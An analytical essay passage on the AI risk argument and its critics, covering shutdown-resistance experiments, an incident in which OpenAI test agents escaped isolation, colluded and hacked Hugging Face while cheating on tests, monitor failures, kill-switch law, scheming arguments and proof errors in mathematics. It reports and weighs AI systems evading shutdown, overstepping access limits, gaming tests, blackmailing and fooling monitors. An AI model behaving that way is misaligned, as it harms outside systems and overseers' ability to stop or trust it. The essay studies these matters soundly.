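Researchers have begun to test whether existing models resist shutdown. Thorstad describes the most comprehensive test, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour. They gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown and kept answering problems between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that this instruction took priority over all others.

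These models seem to behave like the coffee robot. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, suspected a more ordinary explanation, that it was unclear which of two instructions the models should follow. *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* reports their similar tests on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model immediately accepted shutdown 7% of the time in the original set-up, and 84% of the time when instructed in advance to allow it. When the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority over the maths, it complied in all 1,000 trials. It also complied every time when the researchers told it that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. The same instructions worked in every trial with o3 and the smaller o4-mini. Gemini's written reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle.

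Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't rule out a mild preference for staying on, and they don't claim that their wording would work in other situations. They also consider confusion dangerous in itself, because a system that acts in the real world could cause an accident by misunderstanding what its user wants.

A commenter on their post thought they had missed the point. The commenter argued that the models avoided shutdown because it would have stopped them from finishing a task, and that proponents worry about this reasoning, which doesn't require a built-in wish to survive. One of the researchers answered that a goal a user gives a model for one task is very different from a goal the model carries from task to task. The researcher thought that if developers can get a model to put shutdown first by writing an instruction, avoiding the worst long-term goals becomes "pretty tractable". The commenter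 expected this to get harder as developers train systems on longer tasks. They mostly agree about what the models did, but disagree about whether written instructions will still control more capable models.

Resistance under unclear instructions is weak evidence for a survival drive, because a confused model would behave the same way. The trials with clear instructions are more informative. A strong survival drive should have caused at least some resistance in them, but the models showed none. That is good evidence against a strong drive in three models from 2025, though newer models have since surpassed them. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes later experiments in which models interfered with the shutdown of *other* models, and the researchers say their prompts didn't stress the importance of completing a task. Thorstad adds that Palisade's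 maths problems involved no significant harm, so the results don't show what a model would do if people asked it to stop in order to prevent a catastrophe.

### Data centres, revenue and dependence

Other replies are about how companies run AI systems. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, begins with the reply that turning off your phone does nothing to the AI you use on it. The system runs in a company's data centre, and the company earns money from it. This responds to the claim about the switch, because the person who wants to pull the plug usually has no access to the switch. It also bears on the claim about operators, who do have access but would lose revenue by switching the system off.

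The supplement also claims that companies have already explained away warning signs. When models planned to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), companies decided that the models were too incompetent to succeed or that the test was too contrived to matter. Both explanations can be correct, as the DeepMind tests suggest, but a company that always accepts one of them will also accept it when it is wrong.

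The supplement's last reply is that a smarter-than-human system would hide its plans until it could copy itself to computers that nobody would turn off. This defense of Premise 5 depends on Premises 1 and 4, so, like Swoboda and colleagues' reply about checkpoints, it won't persuade a critic who doubts that anyone will build such a system or that the system would want to escape.

Some obstacles to shutdown don't depend on the system's goals. A harmful system might gain influence too quickly for people to react, or so gradually that nobody notices. Engineers keep backups of important software in several places so that it keeps running if one machine fails, but these backups also make it harder to turn off on purpose. People may also come to depend on the system. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to set drug doses and someone reports a 1% chance that the system is dangerous. Shutting it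 down would certainly disrupt treatment, so the hospital has a good reason to wait for better evidence. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports a security executive's warning that companies could lose working processes overnight if a model suddenly became unavailable. Another executive thinks smaller companies are the most exposed because they are more likely to rely on the same few models.

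Even a well-designed shutdown procedure works only if people are willing to use it, and they may not be if they depend on the AI system. Institutions know how to reduce this problem. Hospitals keep generators for power cuts, and they could also keep a simpler, well-tested system ready to take over from an AI system.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff had to decide whether to stop systems that were misbehaving. The company was testing the hacking abilities of several models in environments that it had tried to isolate from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents running on these models got onto the internet, exchanged messages without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had directed them to do this. OpenAI says a main cause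 was that the agents were trying to cheat on their tests by finding the solutions.

An internal team at OpenAI had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. After an outage in early July, the security team removed some of the agents' access and restarted the tests. The people in charge of that response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July and worked out the next day that its own agents were responsible. It then quarantined the model that had driven most of the activity.

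OpenAI could have turned the agents off at any time, and it contained them once it decided to, but that was 22 days after the alert in June. The incident is a counterexample to the claim that operators will always act in time, and it happened at a leading company running its own tests. The supplement's explanation, that companies dismiss warnings to protect revenue, fits less well, because these internal evaluations earned nothing directly and the staff seem to have misunderstood what they were seeing.

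A critic can still hold that operators will usually act before a *catastrophe*. Rohin Shah expects people to learn from smaller failures like this one. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and paused some of its training, which it says caused significant cost and delays. So a company will sometimes stop profitable work for safety, at least after an embarrassing incident. We can't tell from one case whether the company has learned enough to catch the next failure, particularly if the next system is better at hiding.

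The agents' behaviour partly supports both Thorstad and his opponents. Some agents called what the others were doing unethical and refused to take part. Another recognised that it should not harm outside systems and paused, then carried on when a fellow agent told it to go ahead. The agents showed some concern about permission, as Thorstad expects, but not enough to stop all of them.

Much of this account relies on OpenAI's own investigation. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the part of the incident from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June and the shutdown on 19 July.

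### Making shutdown reliable

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), described these weaknesses a year before the incident exposed them. Governments and companies had no shared way of recognising that they were losing control of an AI system, and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. The study also warns that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

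For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Under this rule, staff who don't understand an alert should stop the agents, whereas in June they could let them continue. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a human. It also says that its current monitoring, which did not cover the tests in July, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight.

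An emergency rule is useful only if someone notices the emergency. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested its automated monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. Axios reports that the monitoring missed half of the attacks in every trial and caught only eight of the 40 every time. METR then spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

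Shutdown also becomes harder as a system spreads. An AI agent consists of a language model and a small program, called a harness, that gives the model its instructions and tools. The law professor Thinh Nguyen points out in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that if one company cuts off its model, the harness can switch to another company's. He thinks only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to work. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three ways to stop a rogue system that has already spread around the world: shutting down the internet, setting off a high-altitude nuclear explosion to create an electromagnetic pulse, and building another AI system to destroy the first. All three could do great damage and might not work. Vermeer is also the scientist who called local shutdown trivially easy, so his two statements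 together suggest that people need to act while the system is still in one place.

Even then, the authorities might not be able to cut the power. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) consider the case where a power cut would be most useful, a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut its electricity quickly. If the company refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Data centres also have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid. And officials would first have to find the right hardware. In *Infinite Potential*, a RAND exercise that simulated a White House meeting about a cyberattack by rogue agents, a key need was to work out who or what was behind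 the attack.

Some of these serious problems come from current law, which lawmakers can change. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, Senator John Kennedy tried to fast-track another bill, which would require a kill switch in every advanced model sold in the United States. Senator Rand Paul blocked it, asking whether doctors would have to build one into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Two days later, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told a panel of experts to study the idea. Nearly two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill requiring kill switches, according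 to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026). Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to do it. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) thinks that even who decides remains dangerously unclear.

Engineers can also try to remove a system's reason to resist being shut down. Thorstad discusses work by Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others, who train agents to have no preference between running for a longer and a shorter time. They tested this in simple games in which an agent moves around a grid collecting coins and can press a button to get more time. An ordinary agent learns to press the button if this lets it collect more. The specially trained agents pressed it about half the time, and collected nearly as many coins as they could in whatever time they had. But they gave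 up the extra coins that more time would have brought, and Thorstad argues that this kind of loss, which he calls a safety tax, could be very large in real work. Companies competing to sell the most useful system would be reluctant to accept it, for the commercial reasons behind Premise 2, unless a law required all of them to.

### After the easy reply

A proponent who explains why nobody can simply unplug an advanced AI system shows that having an off switch does not guarantee safety. The switch may be out of reach, the system may interfere with it, or people may decide not to use it, as OpenAI's staff did in June. Readers who doubted Premise 5 because of the switch should now think it more probable, but those who never relied on the switch learn almost nothing. The objection would have failed just as easily if the AI risk argument had a flaw elsewhere, so its failure has a likelihood ratio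 close to 1.

The refutation doesn't show that future systems will have goals that make them resist shutdown. The coffee argument rests on the assumption that a system has a goal and cares about little else. Premises 3 and 4 are about whether training will produce such systems.

Refuting "just unplug it" also doesn't show that reliable shutdown is impossible. Senator Kennedy wants a law because he thinks companies might not build a shutdown mechanism without one, so "you can't just unplug it" doesn't address his concern. If each of the five premises has a probability of 80%, the argument gives a 33% chance of catastrophe. Suppose a critic showed that good monitoring, clear rules and better-designed systems would reduce the probability of Premise 5 to 20%. The chance of catastrophe by this route would then fall to about 8%. Refuting the claim that someone can pull the plug would not answer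 that critic.

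## What better-informed critics found later

In 2013, Armstrong attributed most of the strength of the AI risk argument to its critics' failures. Few people who knew the subject had tried hard to refute the argument by then, but more have tried since. If the early failures were strong evidence that the argument was sound, these later critics should have found few flaws in it.

In the earlier calculation, a hundred critics failed to find a flaw in the argument. That left the argument with an 88% chance of being sound if the critics were independent, but only 53% if they shared a blind spot. Suppose a better-informed critic, who would find a flaw half the time if there were one, then examines the argument. This critic has about a 6% chance of finding a flaw if the earlier critics were independent and about a 24% chance, roughly four times as high, if they shared a blind spot. But proponents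 and critics disagree about which of the criticisms below succeeded.

### A sudden jump and a literal goal

For years the published case for AI risk came mainly from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and Yudkowsky's essays. In a 2018 conference talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Ben Garfinkel described a scenario common in this writing. In it, a single system quickly becomes far more capable than any other system or any person. Its makers then give it a simple goal, such as maximising paperclip production. It pursues the goal literally and turns the world's resources into paperclips, and nobody can stop it.

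Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, doubted several parts of this. He saw no clear reason to expect one system to jump so far ahead. Without a jump, people would probably see weaker systems misbehave first and have time to respond, which makes Premise 5 less likely. He also thought the scenario reversed the usual order of events in machine learning, where developers start with a goal or some form of feedback that shapes the system as it becomes capable. Finally, he questioned the assumption that machines can't learn what people want because people can't state it precisely. Machines have learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters, although nobody can state precisely how to do either. The last two points weaken the support for Premise 3.

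The stock objection "just unplug it" also concerns Premise 5, but it had not exposed the assumption of a jump. The usual reply is that a superintelligent system would outwit anyone who tried to unplug it, which describes a system that has already gained its lead. Better-informed critics had questioned the jump much earlier, and doing so did not require new evidence about AI. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* (2020), Garfinkel named Robin Hanson and Katja Grace as having written good critiques more than a decade before. He also thought that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's influential 2018 post against a sudden takeoff could have appeared in the mid-2000s.

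In *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, a proponent gave the good reply that a system could improve gradually in a closed test environment and escape once it was already superintelligent. This would not require a jump in ability, but the developers would have to misjudge what they had built.

The same proponent conceded that machine learning doesn't fit the paperclip story well, that the case for AI risk needs strengthening, and that "We have no good critics". The proponent also accepted Garfinkel's warning about *justification drift*, in which a community stays just as interested in AI while its reasons change. The post's example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose case had come to rely more on two other ideas: that a system might develop its own goals inside the training process, and that current systems learn flawed copies of human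 concepts, which unusual inputs can expose. The proponent thought these were good arguments but far from conclusive.

Garfinkel also recalls how easy wins affected proponents' confidence. He remembers a feeling, a few years before 2020, that "all existing criticisms of the classic AI risk arguments were weak". Over the next three years, he says, people came to think sudden progress less likely and began to worry about a wider range of dangers. He suspects that they had deferred to each other too much and put too little effort into criticism, but he is unsure and warns that his memory might be exaggerated.

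Others remembered it differently. One participant recalled people at key organisations saying in 2017 that something else had already replaced Bostrom and Yudkowsky's picture. In this account, few individuals changed their minds, and newcomers with different views joined them. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, said that he and others had noticed many problems with the classic arguments, and that he was pessimistic mostly for other reasons. Garfinkel agreed that some people had noticed the problems, and allowed that the newer views might be the mistaken ones. These are a few people's recollections, and they don't show that refuting weak objections made anyone overconfident.

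### From intelligence to power

In a 2022 critique, Grace questions what "goal-directed" means and also challenges the step from intelligence to control in Premise 5. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may spend all day getting a pot of water, while Bob can buy drinks from overseas. Bob owes his power to generations of people who shared their discoveries, and hardly at all to his own intelligence.

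A system somewhat smarter than a person should therefore not be able to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI system's power would also depend on whether people let it own property, earn money or hold important positions. Grace admits that AI systems might be better than people at using shared knowledge and coordinating. Her argument makes a rapid takeover by a few slightly superhuman systems seem less likely, but it applies much less to a large population of far more capable ones.

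She also questions whether small errors in a system's values would be catastrophic, which bears on Premises 3 and 4. She points out that people's values differ too, and nobody thinks that every such difference would ruin the future. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile, so that a system whose goals left out boredom might fill the future with one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that a face without a nose looks wrong too, yet image generators hardly ever leave out the nose. Someone listing human values might forget boredom, as someone drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but systems that learn from large amounts of data make different mistakes.

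Her last objection is that much the same argument applies to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from most people's, seek power and can do things no individual can, but they have not destroyed humanity. Proponents may be able to explain why AI is different, but the argument needs to include that explanation.

The closest stock objection is "AI has no body", which also rests on doubt that thinking gives a system power. Proponents could answer it without working out how much power a given amount of intelligence would bring.

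Proponents who answered Grace said that most of the gaps she identified disappear in a slightly different version of the argument. They argued that developers will not stop at systems a little smarter than a person, so the question is whether they will eventually build some that can overpower everyone. Corporations differ from such systems because they consist of people, who are hard to coordinate and can't increase their abilities as software might. Training rewards results that look good to the people judging them, so a system that tampers with the cameras to make everything look fine would score as well as one that makes everything fine. Its goals could match human values in ordinary situations and be disastrously wrong when it is able to tamper with the cameras.

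This last reply is strong because it describes how training that appears to succeed could still produce large errors. But it replaces the claim that small errors are catastrophic with a claim about what training rewards. The same proponents conceded that some of their judgements rested on intuition rather than quantitative arguments. Grace concluded that existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern", though she couldn't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

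### Two senses of intelligence

In 2022, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon asked whether the standard argument is valid. In their reconstruction, its two main premises are that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the *orthogonality thesis*).

They think each premise needs a different meaning of "intelligence". To surpass people in every respect, a system would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on its own goals. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. If it means general intelligence in both, the orthogonality thesis is doubtful, because a system that can think about anything can also ask whether paperclips are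 worth making. If it means instrumental intelligence in both, it is unclear why the system would surpass people in every respect.

The common objection that such a clever machine would surely realise paperclips are pointless had come close to this point. Proponents usually reply with the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon argue that this reply works for one meaning of "intelligence", while the rest of the argument depends on the other. People could give the reply for years without noticing the problem because it does defeat the objection as most people intend it.

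Proponents can answer that instrumental intelligence is dangerous enough. A system that is extremely good at science, strategy and persuasion could overpower people without questioning its goals. It might also question its goals and keep them, as people often do. Carlsmith's version of the argument, published a year before Müller and Cannon's paper, avoids the ambiguity because its first premise, like Premise 1 here, lists abilities that bring power and doesn't depend on the word "intelligence".

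Müller and Cannon therefore found a fault in one formulation, but another without that fault had already been published. They said they had tried and failed to strengthen the standard argument, and accepted that they might have made a mistake or overlooked a better argument. One proponent told them that valid arguments with plausible premises did exist and that they had not looked hard enough. But rewording Premise 3 doesn't answer the question they raised about it, which is whether a system able to do all this would also revise its goals, and in which direction.

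### Counting possible goals

One reason to accept Premises 3 and 4 is that an AI system might *scheme*, meaning that it behaves well during training so that it can gain power afterward. In a later report, Carlsmith discusses a counting argument that training will probably produce a schemer. According to this argument, many more of the possible goals lead to scheming, because almost any goal could lead a system to behave well until people trust it, whereas a system that values good behavior for its own sake needs a fairly specific goal.

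Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained a neural network to add pairs of numbers below 10,000. There are 100 million such pairs, and the network saw the answers to only 992. It could have memorised those and given any answers to the rest. The share of possible ways to answer the rest that get even half of them right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute. Counting therefore predicts that the network will fail on new problems, but networks do learn to solve them.

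Neural networks can represent bad solutions, but ordinary training avoids them. Belrose and Pope show this with an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones, and they were often close to the networks that ordinary training finds.

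Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should treat all possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a later essay, uses a puzzle called Bertrand's paradox to explain the problem with this rule. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle. If we draw a random straight line from one point on the circle to another, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

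| How to choose the line | Chance that it is longer than a side |
|---|---|
| Pick both endpoints at random on the circle | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles | 1/2 |
| Pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle | 1/4 |

Treating every possibility as equally likely can give different probabilities, depending on which possibilities we count. The share of AI goals that are dangerous likewise depends on how we count goals, and developers don't pick goals at random anyway.

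Yampolskiy had already listed this objection in his 2021 catalogue. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares counting arguments to the creationist claim that working proteins are too rare to have arisen by chance. Most possible proteins are useless, but evolution keeps the ones that work and makes small changes to them.

Defenders of counting arguments had a serious reply to the parody, which was that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. One defender wanted to count programs instead of sets of answers. A simple rule for addition corresponds to a huge number of programs, because anyone can take the shortest one and add lines that do nothing. A program that stores many separate answers has less room for such additions. Counting programs therefore predicts that a network will learn the rule, so the parody fails. Belrose and Pope replied that reasoning about idealised programs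 may not apply to neural networks. The defender admitted having no conclusive proof that scheming is likely and said that several assumptions could be wrong.

Others pointed to evidence that doesn't depend on a counting argument. Job seekers, politicians and people taking tests often misrepresent themselves to get ahead. This is a reason to take scheming seriously, but not to conclude that it is likely. Belrose expects future AI systems to be much more aligned than people are, because developers will have far more control over them than anyone has over other people. This expectation depends on developers using that control well, an assumption at odds with Premise 3.

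Carlsmith welcomed Belrose and Pope's criticism and said it would be an important update if all the arguments for scheming turned out to be wrong. His report had already warned against applying the principle of indifference without considering how training works. He put more weight on a looser version of the counting argument, which he had called "not especially principled". He also thought that critics who believe training actively disfavours schemers should argue for that directly. Evidence that it does could make scheming seem unlikely even to someone who had found the counting argument persuasive.

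In the discussion of *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a commenter still defended counting, arguing that friendly goals are rare on almost any way of counting. The author replied that most possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it no legs, but evolution produces legs easily. We don't know whether training produces friendliness as easily. The author still gives counting arguments some weight, but less the further they are from how developers actually train systems.

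According to Gyges, the counting argument also remains central to MIRI's case. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an advanced system's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however developers train it. Gyges thinks this makes sense only if training picks preferences more or less at random. He overlooks that training could also produce bad goals by rewarding the appearance of good behavior. But this is a reason to think misalignment is likely, which is a much weaker claim than that alignment is "vanishingly unlikely".

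### Predictions that could fail

Barnett and colleagues wrote the most recent of these criticisms, which addresses the same book. They mainly dispute Premises 3 and 5. They founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have an interest in the outcome, and they say their critics tell them their work will destroy the world.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. They think developers will be unable to predict what an AI system wants, just as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that people would enjoy ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can shape a brain only through its genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. They think training is more like how a person learns. Someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending money at interest, for example, will very probably condemn it too.

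They also object that the theory makes no falsifiable predictions about existing systems. Yudkowsky and Soares say a model's good behavior is weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained it to behave well. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings in home-made cookies plans to poison everyone. On Premise 5, they doubt that people will get only one chance to make AI safe. They argue that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world, and that AI systems should pass through a similar stage in which people can find and correct problems.

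Barnett and colleagues ask only for a theory that has made successful predictions about weaker systems, and say that asking for a superintelligence would be unreasonable. Proponents can answer stock objections such as "there is no evidence" and "it's just science fiction" by saying that nobody can have evidence of a superintelligence before one exists, but that reply doesn't answer this criticism.

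Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence in their online supplement, including Claude Opus 4 blackmailing and scheming, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks, and ChatGPT becoming extremely sycophantic after an update. They say this is what "alien drives" would produce. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of it is human behaviour and most of it is rare.

The best reply to this came from a commenter, who argued that a human who became superintelligent would also pose a high risk of disaster, because that person would probably have selfish preferences. Premises 3 and 4 require goals that developers did not intend, and such goals can be entirely human. The "human drives" theory is also open to the complaint that Barnett and colleagues make about its rival. Almost any behaviour would fit it, because models learn from human writing and people have done so many terrible things.

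Other commenters rejected the demand for empirical evidence. They argued that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are much more capable, and that logical arguments count too. They may be right, but if a dangerous system and a safe one would behave equally well today, good behaviour today has a likelihood ratio of 1 and supports neither side. Proponents then need other support for Premise 3, and the comparison with evolution is itself disputed. These commenters conceded little, and the essay did not lead them to a new version of the argument, as some earlier criticism had done.

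### Hidden gaps or discarded versions

The AI risk argument may have had gaps that years of refuting weak objections did not reveal. Or its central claims may have held up, and critics found faults only in particular ways of stating them.

If the case for AI risk had hidden gaps, informed critics should have been able to find them without new evidence, in steps that stock objections had not tested. Much of the record fits this. Hanson and Grace questioned sudden jumps long before most proponents lost confidence in them. Grace wrote her 2022 list from objections that occurred to her, without first reviewing the literature. A proponent had already catalogued the objection to counting arguments. Barnett and colleagues' argument fits less well, because it relies partly on new evidence about how recent language models behave.

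If only particular formulations failed, the argument should still work without the faulty steps, and some of the people who found the faults should still be worried. The evidence fits this explanation too. The five premises don't include a sudden jump or rely on the orthogonality thesis or a counting argument. Garfinkel still considered AI safety a high priority in 2020, and Grace called the risk reasonable to worry about. But Belrose and Pope saw very little reason left to fear scheming.

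An argument can keep its core and still become much weaker. Suppose a proponent thinks a sudden jump has a 50% chance, and that people would fail to contain the systems 90% of the time with a jump and 40% without one. The probability of Premise 5 is then 65%. If Garfinkel persuades the proponent that a jump has only a 10% chance, the probability of Premise 5 falls to 45%. With the other four premises at 80% each, the chance of catastrophe falls by about a third, from about 27% to about 18%, though the argument keeps all five premises and its conclusion is still worrying.

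This suggests a way to tell an honest repair from justification drift. Proponents who lose a supporting reason should become less confident, unless they have found a new reason that is at least as good. Nobody seems to have tracked the same proponents' estimates through these disputes. Garfinkel remembers opinions shifting, while another participant remembers individuals hardly changing. Carlsmith raised his estimate of the risk a year after his report. He may have had good reasons, but we can't tell from his estimate how he or anyone else responded to a particular criticism.

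Failed objections to an argument also don't fully support a repaired version of it. The critics whose failure impressed Armstrong in 2013 were responding to what proponents had published by then. If a proponent now relies on the claim that training rewards the appearance of good behavior, the failure of objections to the paperclip story is almost no evidence for that claim.

These five criticisms were selected for their prominence, so we can't use them to estimate how often a capable critic finds a flaw. Doing so would repeat the mistake of a proponent who picks five weak criticisms. The calculation with 6% and 24% requires a count of informed people who examined the argument closely and found nothing wrong with it, and such people rarely publish a paper saying so. The record therefore contains too little evidence to estimate how large the gaps were, but it does show that defeating stock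 objections left these steps largely untested, which is true on both readings.

### Evidence from AI systems

Armstrong told readers to look at how critics had fared because there was not yet any other way to test the AI risk argument. Readers can now test it to some extent against AI systems' behaviour. Barnett and colleagues agree with their opponents that the blackmail and cheating happened, though they disagree about what the behaviour means.

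Some AI behavior in 2025 and 2026 supports the argument. The agents that broke into Hugging Face pursued a goal nobody at OpenAI had intended, which bears on Premises 3 and 4. Other behavior counts against the argument, such as models accepting shutdown in every trial once their instructions were clear. Neither result shows what a far more capable system would do, but both are evidence because they could have turned out differently.

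Even modest evidence of this kind can outweigh a long record of defeating weak objections. An observation twice as likely if Premise 3 is true as if it is false has a likelihood ratio of 2, while a thousand failed objections from critics with a shared blind spot had a joint ratio of 1.11.

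## Flaws that surfaced late in mathematics and computer security

A LessWrong user worried about AI partly because the counterarguments were so poor. To learn how well that reasoning had worked in the past, the user asked for examples of arguments that most people had found ridiculous but could not rebut well, and whether those arguments had turned out to be right. One participant hoped to get a percentage from the answers and apply it to Yudkowsky's case for AI risk.

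People suggested many ideas that had sounded absurd but proved true, including germ theory, evolution and plate tectonics. The false ones included phlogiston, caloric (a fluid that was supposed to carry heat) and cold fusion. Someone mentioned the Malthusian prediction that population would outgrow the food supply, which critics had once answered with little more than "somehow it will be fine". Someone else cited Bertrand Russell's 1961 argument that nuclear weapons left extinction, barbarism and a world government as the only possible futures, none of which has happened.

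A list like this can't show how often ridiculed ideas are true, because people mostly remember the ones that turn out to be. Suppose there were 1,000 ridiculed ideas and 50 were true. If people remember 40 of the true ones and 19 of the false ones, 68% of the ideas on their list will be true, although the real rate is 5%. Phlogiston and caloric are also the wrong kind of example, because many scientists of the time accepted them. A correct prediction of human extinction could not appear on the list, because nobody would be left to add it.

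To get a usable failure rate, someone has to choose a set of claims before knowing which will fail, and later be able to find out which did. Both are sometimes possible in mathematics and computer security.

### Kempe's proof

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough for any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Alfred Kempe, a London barrister who had studied mathematics under Arthur Cayley at Cambridge, announced a proof in 1879.

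Several able people examined Kempe's proof or worked with it. According to MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*, the mathematician William Story read the paper before publication and simplified parts of it. He then presented it at Johns Hopkins University to an audience that included Charles Peirce, who had tried to prove the theorem himself. In Edinburgh, P. G. Tait became interested after Kempe published an improved version, and wrote two papers on the subject.

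In 1890, Percy Heawood found the flaw in Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem. Kempe freed up a colour for the last country by swapping two colours along a chain of neighbouring countries. When the last country had five neighbours, he sometimes needed two swaps at once. Each swap works alone, but the first can break a chain that the second relies on. Sipka writes in *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem* that this subtlety had escaped the rest of the mathematics community. Kempe himself reported the mistake to the London Mathematical Society and admitted that he could not fix it. In 1896, Charles de la Vallée Poussin pointed out the same error, apparently unaware of Heawood's paper.

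Kempe's proof survived for eleven years, but none of its early readers seems to have been trying to find a flaw in it. Crilly (2005) notes in *Arthur Cayley FRS and the four-colour map problem* that Cayley had encouraged Kempe to publish. Peirce and Tait were pursuing their own work on the problem. The AI risk argument has an advantage here, because many of its critics would be delighted to refute it.

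When Heawood found the flaw in Kempe's proof of the four color theorem, he removed the best reason to believe the theorem but gave no reason to think it false. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, using 1,200 hours of computer time and a method that included Kempe's chains. A fatal flaw in the AI risk argument would likewise leave open whether AI is dangerous.

### How often published proofs are wrong

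Kempe's proof is famous because it failed, so we can't use it to estimate how many other proofs have hidden flaws. In *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (2022), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport got a rough figure by going through all 84 reviews that the algebraist George Bergman had written for a journal that reviews published mathematics. Bergman read papers unusually carefully, and 28 of his reviews, a third, reported what Lamport considered a serious error. In 11 of those, a stated result was wrong, and in the other 17 the problem was in the proof, as with Kempe.

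Lamport warns that the papers were not a random sample, that they all came from one small field, and that he had to judge which errors were serious. But the papers had all passed whatever checks their journals carried out, and one careful reader still found serious errors in a third of them.

In *The error rate of algorithm analyses*, Bernstein (2025) compares Lamport's figure with the rate of official corrections, which was well under 1% of papers in almost every area of mathematics. If a third of papers are seriously flawed and fewer than 1% are corrected, a flawed paper has less than a 3% chance of being corrected. The absence of a correction therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.03 in favor of the paper being sound. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different sets of papers, but it suggests that the lack of a published correction is almost no evidence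 that a proof is sound.

A critic who finds one flaw can still miss others. Bernstein, a cryptographer, gives the example of XCB, a method of encrypting disks. A 2007 paper claimed to prove it secure, and it became a standard in 2010. Later researchers found a mistake in the proof that made XCB breakable for unusual block lengths, and published a new proof for normal ones. In October 2024, two teams broke it for normal lengths too. Both peer-reviewed proofs contained the same fatal flaw.

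### Cracking contests

Companies sometimes offer a prize to anyone who can break their security products, then treat an unclaimed prize as evidence that the products are secure. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier argues in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram* (1998) that these contests prove very little.

Contestants often face conditions that real attackers wouldn't. Many companies keep the design secret, and most academic experts don't bother to reconstruct it. Schneier lists several ciphers that were in wide use for years before researchers saw how they worked and broke them within months. The prizes are also too small. At $125 an hour, $10,000 pays for two weeks of an expert's time, and the expert may find nothing or lose to someone faster.

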